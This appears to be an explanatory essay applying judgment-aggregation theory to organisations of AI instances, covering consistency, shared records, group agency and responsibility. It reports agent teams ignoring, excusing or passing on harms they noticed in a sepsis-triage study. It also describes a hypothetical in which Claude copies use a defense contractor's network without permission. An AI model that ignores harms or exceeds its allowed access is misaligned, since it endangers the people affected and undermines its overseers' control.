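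The theorem covers individuals as well as groups. A single AI model that contradicts itself when it answers linked questions in separate sessions can therefore reach different final positions depending on which question comes first. List also shows that groups cannot always avoid path dependence, and that people can exploit it by manipulating the agenda or their votes. In the party, the 25 members who want more defence spending and no cuts elsewhere will get both the defence rise and the cuts if everybody votes honestly in the original order. If those 25 pretend to oppose the defence rise in June, it fails by 60 votes to 40. The party's earlier decisions then don't settle the September question, and the cuts also fail by 60 votes to 40. This benefits the 25 if they care more about protecting other spending than about defence.

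Copies of one model with a common goal have little reason to vote this way. But their organisation still makes decisions in some order, perhaps just the order in which tasks reached a queue. It can test whether the order mattered by giving fresh instances the full list of linked questions and asking each instance to answer all of them. If the majority answers are consistent, no order would have changed the result. If they conflict, the latest decision depended partly on the order, and somebody should review it.

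### When the members are AI instances

A human board member remembers roughly what the board decided in January, but an AI instance doesn't unless the organisation puts that information into its input. For *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) built teams of AI agents to study safety. Each agent worked in its own conversation, without sharing its reasoning or chat history, and could learn about the others' work only through messages and files in a common folder.

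Without a record, even a steady model soon contradicts itself. Take the earlier model that finds both a valid contract and a breach 90 per cent of the time, and only one or only the other 5 per cent of the time each. Three copies that vote on a whole case contradict themselves just 1.35 per cent of the time. Now suppose that one instance rules on the contract in March, another on the breach in June and a third on liability in September, and that none of them sees an earlier ruling. There are two ways for the rulings to clash:

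- The first two instances say yes and the third says no, with probability 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.1, or 9.0 per cent.
- The third says yes although at least one of the others said no, with probability 0.9 × (1 − 0.95²), or 8.8 per cent.

The organisation therefore contradicts itself about 18 per cent of the time. The figure rises to 48 per cent if the model is equally likely to find a contract and a breach, only a contract, or only a breach. Taking a large vote in each session would solve the problem for the steady model but make a contradiction almost certain for the model with equal odds. Showing the third instance the first two rulings and telling it to reason from them works for both models.

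After a year or two, however, the record may be too long for any instance to read before every decision, so the instance has to rely on a search or a summary. Suppose a search finds each relevant entry 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. An instance can notice a contradiction that involves two earlier entries, like the party's, only if the search finds both, which happens 64 per cent of the time. If the new question depends on ten earlier findings, the search returns all ten only 11 per cent of the time. It is safer to file each decision under the questions it affects when the group makes it, while somebody still knows which questions those are.

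Summaries can lose the fact that matters most. LLM Wiki's *Multi-Agent Misalignment* describes a 2026 experiment by Rohit Krishnan with a simulated company, Helios Field Services, that broke a service agreement. The cause involved a decision about approving a hold. The finance agent mentioned only "release timing", the engineering agent relied on that wording and left out the decision, and the operations agent passed on little more than a handoff note. By the sixth round the company's official record omitted the cause, although each agent had acted reasonably in its role. This is a second-hand account of one simulation, so it shows how a record can lose an important fact but not how often this happens. An organisation can guard against this by having instances link each summary to the original document and consult the original whenever a decision depends on it.

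Changing the model can make a group's views inconsistent even when every vote is unanimous. Suppose that in March copies of an old version all read a clause in a supply agreement as binding, and the firm records a duty to buy. In September copies of a new version all read the same clause as a statement of intent, and decide that the firm may buy elsewhere. Each instance was consistent, but the firm's record now contradicts itself. If the sales department still runs the old version while the legal department runs the new one, the two readings can appear on the same day.

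Model versions from one developer can differ a good deal. Srinivasan and colleagues compared five of Anthropic's models on two programming tasks. On one task, the choice of model explained 24 per cent of the variation in safety scores between runs, and how the team was organised explained a further 6 per cent. On the other, the choice of model explained 5 per cent and the team's organisation 16 per cent.

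| Feature of the organisation | Same judgments? | Same judging? |
|---|---|---|
| Instances have no memory of earlier sessions | No | Yes |
| Each instance reads a different part of a long record | No | Yes |
| Old and new versions work side by side | No | No |

When only the judgments differ, the organisation can bring its instances back into line by giving them the same entries to read. That doesn't work for two versions that draw different conclusions from the same entries. Instances of one version can become like different versions if they keep their own notes. A note that a supplier delivered late is evidence that another instance can read. But a note such as "treat this supplier's excuses with suspicion" acts as an instruction, and instances that collect different instructions gradually stop judging alike.

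Before changing versions, an organisation can rerun its recorded decisions on the new model. If the new version agrees with 194 of 200 decisions, the organisation must either reverse each of the other six, along with whatever depended on it, or keep it and tell the new version to reason from it. A new version that has to reason from an old decision is like a director who joins a board mid-year and must work from commitments he or she would have opposed.

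### Who reads the record

Keeping a record doesn't ensure that anybody checks decisions against it. *Aligning AI Teams* offers the best evidence on this problem, although it measured safety, not logical consistency. It compared a single agent with a team of nine running the same model. The team had a project manager, who split up the work, and eight programmers, who could not message one another directly.

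In the main task, the agents used 400 patient records to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The researchers tested it on another 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The team's goals were to catch at least 95 per cent of the sepsis cases (the share caught was the safety score) and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Much like the party in September, the team had commitments that it could not meet together, because treating even the 27 patients needed to meet the first goal would bring the average cost to $1,445.

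Teams running Claude Mythos Preview scored about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent running the same model. The gap was about 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In the second task, agents built a program that recommends news articles and had to choose between avoiding misinformation and attracting views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. We can therefore learn little about how a team will behave by testing single agents, and a team's behaviour on one task may not predict its behaviour on another.

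The researchers then tried changes to the team, running each combination of model and arrangement about 30 times. The table shows how many points each arrangement added to the ordinary team's safety score, averaged across the five models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| Safety document written by the manager | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| One programmer named as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
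| Document and lead together | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead could change any file in the project to fix a problem, whoever had written it. Every programmer received the document, which set out what the whole system had to achieve. Only the lead and the document together helped reliably. The lead accounted for most of the improvement on the sepsis task and almost none on the news task, where the document alone did better. Group chat recovered 54 points for Mythos Preview on the sepsis task but did nothing for Opus 4.6. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

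Another model read the transcripts to find out why the teams did worse. In the sepsis task, agents in teams tested the finished program less often than a single agent did, so they saw its failures less often. When they did see one, they were less likely to fix it and more likely to ignore it, excuse it or leave it to another agent. On average, some agent noticed the harm in only about 27 per cent of ordinary team runs on the sepsis task and 7 per cent on the news task. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84 per cent of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task, but only 16 per cent on the news task, where the result was not statistically significant. The researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random, so the percentages don't prove what caused the gap.

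The safety document seems to have helped by making each agent more cautious about its own part. It did not make agents test more or notice more. If a record of past decisions works the same way, publishing it will make instances more careful but won't lead any of them to compare a new decision with the whole record. That job needs an owner with the power to reopen another department's decision, much like the limited authority List and Pettit suggest. This inference extends results from short programming projects to decisions spread over months, and all five models came from one developer.

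If the record's owner is another copy, it may overlook whatever the other copies overlooked. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes this danger for any set of reviewers with the same training. Software can do the purely logical part of the checking. If the organisation stores each decision as an explicit proposition, along with the rules that connect them, a program can search the whole record for contradictions before a new decision takes effect. A person or a different model then has to judge only whether the entries describe the decisions correctly, and which decision to give up when two conflict.

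## Decide whether the result is a group agent

An organisation that pools its evidence, settles disagreements by a fixed rule and checks each decision against its record will usually give the same answer whichever member replies. It may then be an agent in its own right. If it is, outsiders can predict its actions from what it believes and wants, and they may be able to blame it for harm it causes. The answer also affects how many parties they are dealing with, since a thousand instances of one model could be a thousand actors or one.

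### Questions to ask of an organisation

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) sets out three conditions for agency that List and Pettit had used in their book *Group Agency* (2011). An agent must have beliefs, meaning that it represents the world in some way; goals, meaning that it favours some outcomes over others; and the ability to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs. Someone who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes to get it meets all three. The conditions don't include consciousness or a body, and the book's motivating example of an agent is a robot.

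An agent also has to meet some standard of rationality, because contradictory beliefs cannot guide action. List and Pettit allow for lapses, but in their view we treat a group as an agent only if we see inconsistency in its attitudes as a fault. People contradict themselves too, but they usually accept that a contradiction is a fault.

Many groups of people are not group agents. The pedestrians on a street have no joint beliefs or goals. List says the same of workers on strike and of villagers who cooperate to provide something they all need. They act together, but only the individuals are agents.

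For an organisation, the conditions become questions that somebody can go and check:

| Requirement | Question | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Where would you look up the organisation's view on a matter? | Two departments give different answers, and both are official |
| Goals | What decides between two tasks that compete for the same money? | Whichever instance spends first |
| Action | What changes when the organisation changes its mind? | Instances go on acting on the old view |
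| Rationality | Who has to act when two of its views conflict? | Nobody, or somebody who cannot reopen a decision |

The firm recorded in March that it had a duty to buy from a supplier, then decided in September, after a change of model, that it could buy elsewhere. If somebody notices the conflict and has to reverse one of the decisions, the firm has only made a mistake. If the sales and legal departments both carry on regardless, the firm has no view on the matter, although each department may be an agent.

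Pettit (2023) distinguishes five elements of group agency: flexible purposes, members who acquiesce, an authorised voice, the construction of that voice, and a capacity for commitment. In *How to tell if a group is an agent* (2014), he emphasises commitment, arguing that all the group agents we recognise can make contracts and commitments, as people can. Copies of an AI model would probably acquiesce more readily than people do. Commitment is harder for them, because an instance that starts work in September can keep a promise made in March only if it finds a record of it.

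An observer can also judge whether the group is an agent by trying to predict its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett counts anything as an intentional system if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as one. For List, successful prediction is evidence of agency, but it is not what makes something an agent. In an organisation staffed by language models, any instance can write a fluent account of what "we" believe, even if no other instance acts on it, so the departments' actions are better evidence of agency than their reports.

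### Why the group's view may differ from its members' views

Even if an organisation passes all these tests, "the organisation believes" might still be shorthand for "most of its members believe". List and Pettit's main argument against this reading starts from the discursive dilemma.

They accept that a group's attitudes *supervene* on those of its members, meaning that the group's attitudes cannot differ unless something differs among the members. Two courts that use the same rule and whose judges hold exactly the same views will make the same findings. What remains open is which of the judges' views fix a particular finding. Compare two courts that both use the premise-based rule:

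| | Judge 1 finds | Judge 2 finds | Judge 3 finds | Who would find liability? | Court's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern court | Contract only | Breach only | Both | Judge 3 | Liable |
| Southern court | Contract only | Contract only | Both | Judge 3 | Not liable |

Each judge has the same opinion on liability in both courts, but the verdicts differ. No formula that used only those opinions could produce both verdicts. The difference comes from Judge 2's view of the breach.

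List and Pettit made the general argument in *Group agency and supervenience* (2006). The impossibility theorems show that a group cannot in general be rational if it decides each proposition only from its members' views on that proposition. A rational group's judgments must therefore depend on its members' judgments on all the propositions taken together. Group agency is still not mysterious, because the members' contributions determine everything the group thinks.

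It also makes talk of the group's mind useful for prediction. If you asked the northern judges about liability, you would expect the wrong verdict. You would predict better by asking what the court has accepted so far and expecting it to reason from that. In Pettit's employee-owned company, the firm concludes that it should buy the protection, though none of its owners agrees. List and Pettit compare this with psychology, where we predict what people will do from their beliefs and desires rather than their neurons.

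The argument does not cover an organised group in which one appointed member decides everything. The group's view on each proposition is then that member's view, so the group can be consistent without having a mind distinct from the member's.

### What the critics dispute

Sylvan's *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that List and Pettit make an invalid inference. They note that a group must often believe what few members believe, and that its beliefs may depend on members' views about other propositions. They conclude that facts about the group do not readily reduce to facts about individuals and cannot be predicted from them. The two courts show why this might not follow. A clerk who knows the rule and every judge's votes on the contract and the breach can work out both verdicts.

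List and Pettit replied to Sylvan and three other critics in *Episteme* the same year. Their book had already stated the claim modestly. In a passage quoted in Spiegel's *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (2026), they call their arguments "epistemological" because the arguments concern how difficult it is to derive the group's attitudes from the members'. On that reading, the claim is stronger for some groups than for others. If an organisation stores every vote of every instance, the derivation is easy at first, but it becomes harder as decisions build on earlier ones, because it then requires the whole history and the order of events.

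Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, accepts the theorems and takes them to show that the intentions we ascribe to groups cannot all be both fully rational and determined by applying a rule to the members' attitudes. List and Pettit keep rationality and give up the rule. Flanagan objects that this assumes we can recognise a group's intention without knowing the rule behind it, which he thinks we cannot do.

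We can learn what a person intends without studying any neurons, because the person can tell us. A prime minister's spokesman can report the minister's intention because the minister told him. A group's spokesman can rely only on the members' votes and the rule that turns them into decisions, because no one person's intention is the group's. Flanagan concludes that if we do succeed in identifying group intentions, a rule must fix them, and we must give up the requirement that groups be rational. Groups need only meet a weaker standard, such as not preferring x to y, y to z and z to x.

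The way people talk about courts supports him. In *National Mutual Insurance Co. v. Tidewater Transfer Co.* (1949), Justice Felix Frankfurter complained in dissent that "conflicting minorities in combination" had produced the result, yet people still say that the court decided the case. His argument is weaker for groups whose behaviour reveals their intentions. Outsiders can often infer a company's strategy from its prices and purchases without knowing how its board votes. Flanagan doubts that behaviour could reveal something as specific as a decision to offer a particular contract, but people can look up such a decision if the organisation keeps a written record.

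An organisation that can choose its own rules can also be rational while following them. The theorems exclude rules that settle each proposition separately, but a premise-based rule is both explicit and consistent. Flanagan objects that imposing consistency in advance leaves out reflection, which he considers part of rationality. But he allows that a group would be reflecting, by following a rule, if it voted on which of its conflicting views to revise. His complaint is that groups don't usually do this. An organisation of AI instances could do it every time a conflict appeared, so his complaint describes how courts behave without showing a limit on what a group can be.

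*Must Group Agents Be Rational?* (Sugden 2012), a critical notice of List and Pettit's book, is also about the demand for rationality. The question is fair, because people often give different answers when somebody rewords a question, and nobody concludes that they are not agents. If rationality meant never holding inconsistent views, hardly any person or company would qualify. List and Pettit's standard is easier to defend if it only requires that a contradiction count as a fault and that somebody be able to correct it.

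Spiegel goes furthest and denies that group agents exist. She prefers the account of human cooperation given by the psychologist Michael Tomasello, in which early humans learned to hunt together by adopting a common goal, such as catching an antelope, and dividing the roles. Individuals synchronise their intentions, and she sees no need for a further entity. She attacks the case for group agents at three points:

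- **Simplicity.** It may be convenient to describe a state or a firm as one agent, but convenience doesn't make the agent real. The laws of thermodynamics are simpler than those of statistical mechanics, and yet they reduce to them.
- **Dependence.** The discursive dilemma shows that combining the members' views has failed. The remedy is to relax a condition until the members can accept the result, and calling that result a group mind adds nothing.
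- **Responsibility.** When the US consumer-protection authority fined Facebook about five billion dollars over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, the cost could fall on employees and investors who had known nothing about it.

List's answer on simplicity is that if we cannot explain something's behaviour without ascribing a property to it, we have a provisional reason to believe it has the property, just as physicists have reason to believe in electromagnetic fields. Economists and political scientists explain firms and states by ascribing goals to them. Spiegel's comparison with thermodynamics also helps List, because physicists who reduce temperature to the motion of particles still hold that gases have temperatures. On responsibility, List and Pettit argue that penalising a group gives its members a reason to restrain whoever acts for it. Spiegel acknowledges that whether this works better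 than pursuing individuals is an empirical question.

Her alternative is harder to apply to AI. It explains a group in terms of its individual members, who must at least tacitly agree to be a group. With software, it is unclear whether the individual is the model, the instance or the instance with its briefing, and we would have to decide that before applying her theory.

### One agent running many times

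List and Pettit developed their theory for human members, so applying it to copies of an AI model is an inference. If the copies always hold the same judgments, then under any rule that respects unanimity, the group's view on each proposition is the same as each member's, and the argument for a separate group mind no longer applies.

The organisation can then be described either as one agent running many times or as the simplest kind of group agent, whose members happen to agree about everything. Rovane (2019) gives some support to the first description. She argues that the usual examples of group agency are better seen as individual agency realised at the level of a group.

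| | One agent running many times | Simplest group agent |
|---|---|---|
| Whose beliefs are they? | The agent's, which every instance expresses | The organisation's, which every instance also holds |
| What does another instance add? | More work by the same agent | A new member |
| An instance signs a contract without authority | The agent has signed it | The organisation has not |

The two descriptions predict the same votes, so we have to choose between them by looking at how the members act. Suppose a hundred copies read the same stock report, and each correctly judges that the firm needs one more pump. The firm gets a hundred pumps if each copy orders one, and none if each expects another copy to do it. The copies agree about the world and want the same outcome, but a copy that knows one of them should order a pump still doesn't know whether to order it itself. A single person would order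 the pump and then know that the job was done.

The firm therefore needs some organisation, such as a rota, a purchasing department or a shared order book, because being copies does not by itself make its members one actor. Unorganised copies could agree on everything and still fail List's condition on action.

The original argument returns as soon as the copies' judgments differ. Three things commonly make them differ:

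- **Evidence.** In the late-delivery dispute, each of three copies read part of the correspondence and two of them rejected liability. Under the premise-based rule the organisation accepts it, against the view of most of its members.
- **Memory.** One instance may find a contract in March and another a breach in June. If the organisation's rules derive liability from the record, it can hold that view after both instances have ended, before any running instance has considered the question.
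- **Users.** An instance that works for the buyer and one that works for the seller have different goals. The organisation may have a third, such as settling disputes cheaply, which neither pursues for its own sake.

With three instances and the premise-based rule, the organisation departs from its members' majority on liability exactly when their votes form the discursive dilemma. That happens 22 per cent of the time for the model that is equally likely to find both conditions, only a contract or only a breach, and 1.35 per cent of the time for the steadier model. By this measure, having a mind of its own is a matter of degree, and the degree can change without replacing any members. Giving every member the same file makes the organisation more like one agent running many times, while dividing the file among them makes it less so.

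### Shared goals are not shared judgments

Some writers expect copies to act as one because they would want the same things. *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, describes a hypothetical Google staffed entirely by AIs. Copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace 30,000 middle managers, review every code change and answer every customer.

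A principal-agent problem arises when someone acting for another person has different aims. Patel expects none among the employees of such a firm, because every copy would work for the company's profits and have the judgment to see what matters most. The company could run much more like "the product of a single mind". He is only 25 per cent sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work. He also expects a worse conflict between the AI managers, who would know everything about the company, and the shareholders, who would know almost nothing.

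Shared goals would keep employees from working against the company, but would not give it a single mind. A copy that has read the customers' complaints may promise a repair on the same day that a copy that has read the test results cancels the product, though both want to raise profits. Patel's remedy is merging, in which a central model would keep absorbing what its copies had learned, through summaries, shared internal representations or direct changes to its parameters. Merging pools evidence, but between merges the copies are again members who have read different files. Patel expects almost no miscommunication, but he suggests in a footnote that copies should perhaps keep communicating in discrete symbols, because compressing a message can produce insight. Compression can also leave out facts that another department needs.

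Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers software that emulates particular human brains. He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations that are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. The group could save an emulation's state when it was most alert, start a copy from that state for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times over. The group could also test its copies' loyalties exhaustively and replace each copy with a fresh one before experience changed its values.

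In a competitive market, he argues, such groups would outbid emulations that cared about their own survival. They might also be more willing to fight. If a first strike would destroy an enemy but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population, individuals who cared about themselves would hold back. A superorganism could soon replace the dead, so it would regard the loss as no worse than the routine deletion of its members.

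Shulman's definition of a superorganism requires its members to share aims and be willing to die for them, but doesn't require them to agree about the facts. Resetting the members to the same saved state makes them judge alike, but it also erases what they have learned since. The superorganism must therefore keep that knowledge in a record outside its members, who would agree about a new case only if they read the same entries.

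The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that even members with perfectly matching values may coordinate badly. He also doubts that values are easy to keep the same. Values may be hard to separate from the rest of a large mind, and parts of a system that adapt to different circumstances may come to want different things. Constant resets would prevent this but reduce innovation. The emulation that is best on average across all tasks may be much worse at each task than a specialist, and there may be no easy way to merge the specialists into one mind.

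Hanson thinks that property rights, contracts and trade could secure most of the gains more cheaply. An emulation could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for itself. He grants that workers copied from one intensively trained emulation would share values more easily and coordinate a little better, but he sees no reason to expect this to extend to a whole civilisation.

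The theory of judgment aggregation supports Hanson's main point, because the impossibility theorems do not mention the members' goals. The three copies in the delivery dispute could have identical goals and would still produce the contradictory majority. Conversely, judges with opposed politics can produce consistent majorities if their views line up along a single dimension. The claims about copies therefore need different things:

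| Claim | Members must share goals? | Judgments must be consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| No employee works against the company | Yes | No |
| Members sacrifice themselves for the group | Yes | No |
| The firm runs like a single mind | Yes | Yes |
| A court gives reasons that people can rely on | No | Yes |
| The organisation is a group agent | Only enough to go along with its goals | Yes, in the group's own views |

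Neither Patel nor Shulman tests the claims experimentally. The nearest evidence comes from Paliskara and colleagues, who tested booking agents and found that teams of agents running the same model generally did worse than a single agent. However, each agent in a team served a different user.

### Who answers for it, and how many there are

List regards group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence, in which the hardware is social rather than electronic. Group agents and electronic AI systems can both cause harm for which no person seems fully to blame. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found carelessness throughout the company that operated the ferry, but the law held nobody adequately responsible because it did not treat the company as a responsible agent. List calls this a responsibility gap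 and expects autonomous AI systems to create more such gaps.

List does not think that causing such harm is enough to make something responsible, since a hurricane can cause harm without being responsible for it. An agent is fit to be held responsible if it can make judgments about right and wrong and respond to them, has reasonable access to the information it needs, and has control over its choices. He thinks that well-run companies can meet these conditions, for example through ethics committees, and that AI systems could in principle.

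Whether an organisation of copies has consistent views affects whether it meets these conditions. Pettit calls a group "conversable" if people can challenge it with reasons and get reasons back. An injured customer cannot do that if the sales department accepts the contract, the legal department denies it and nobody has to reconcile the two positions. An organisation whose summaries leave out crucial facts may also lack the information it needs to judge its own conduct.

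The people behind the organisation remain responsible for their own part in it. List names those who design or authorise a system and those who knowingly operate it. He thinks regulators should permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or legal representatives who take over their responsibility, are fit to be held responsible. As a fallback, he suggests strict liability, under which owners or operators pay for harm even if they were not at fault.

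List also points out that a company's members fix its attitudes through their own, whereas people only cause an AI system to have its attitudes, much as parents influence a child. In an organisation staffed by AI instances, the instances' judgments fix the organisation's views, as in any group, but its human owners and designers only influence those views. The organisation may therefore reach a conclusion that no instance held and no person foresaw.

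Before anyone can assign blame, they must work out which AI acted. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household in 2030 that lets Claude speed up its internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models. Three months later, FBI agents report that the home network has been using a defense contractor's access point without permission. Arbel and colleagues ask whether the eighteen Claudes are one agent, because they began as identical copies, or eighteen, because each has its own task and memory.

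Arbel and colleagues separate two problems that the law has to solve. *Thin* identity connects each action by an AI to a responsible human. *Thick* identity sorts AIs into lasting units with stable, coherent goals, so that the law can give those units incentives directly. Arbel and colleagues think that thin identity is not enough, because owners often cannot foresee or monitor what their agents do. If only employers were liable for their employees' crimes, an employee who committed murder would face no punishment. The law also has to identify the right AI, because penalizing the wrong one has no deterrent effect.

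Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a legal entity that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits, and it would act only through a secure digital certificate. The human owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could grant limited permissions to other AIs. Since AIs need money and computing power for almost any goal, the manager would have reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would lose their resources and disappear. They expect the surviving A-corps to behave as coherent agents that respond to the threat of damages.

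The certificate shows which acts are the A-corp's own, roughly as an authorised voice does for a group in Pettit's account. The rest of the argument predicts how a market would settle in the long run, and a good deal of harm could happen first. It also mainly concerns goals, and two departments with the same goal can still sign contracts that the A-corp cannot both honour. The resulting losses might drive inconsistent A-corps out of the market too, but a careful owner would want to find the inconsistency before it bankrupted the company.

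The number of agents to count among the eighteen Claudes depends on the purpose of the count. An investigator looking for the human who set them to work can treat them as one, because they all started from one household's request. Someone who wants to know how much their agreement proves should count them as about 1.9 independent witnesses, if the correlation between their errors is 0.5. A court that wants to deter them has to count the separate pools of resources they control, because a fine would reduce those resources.
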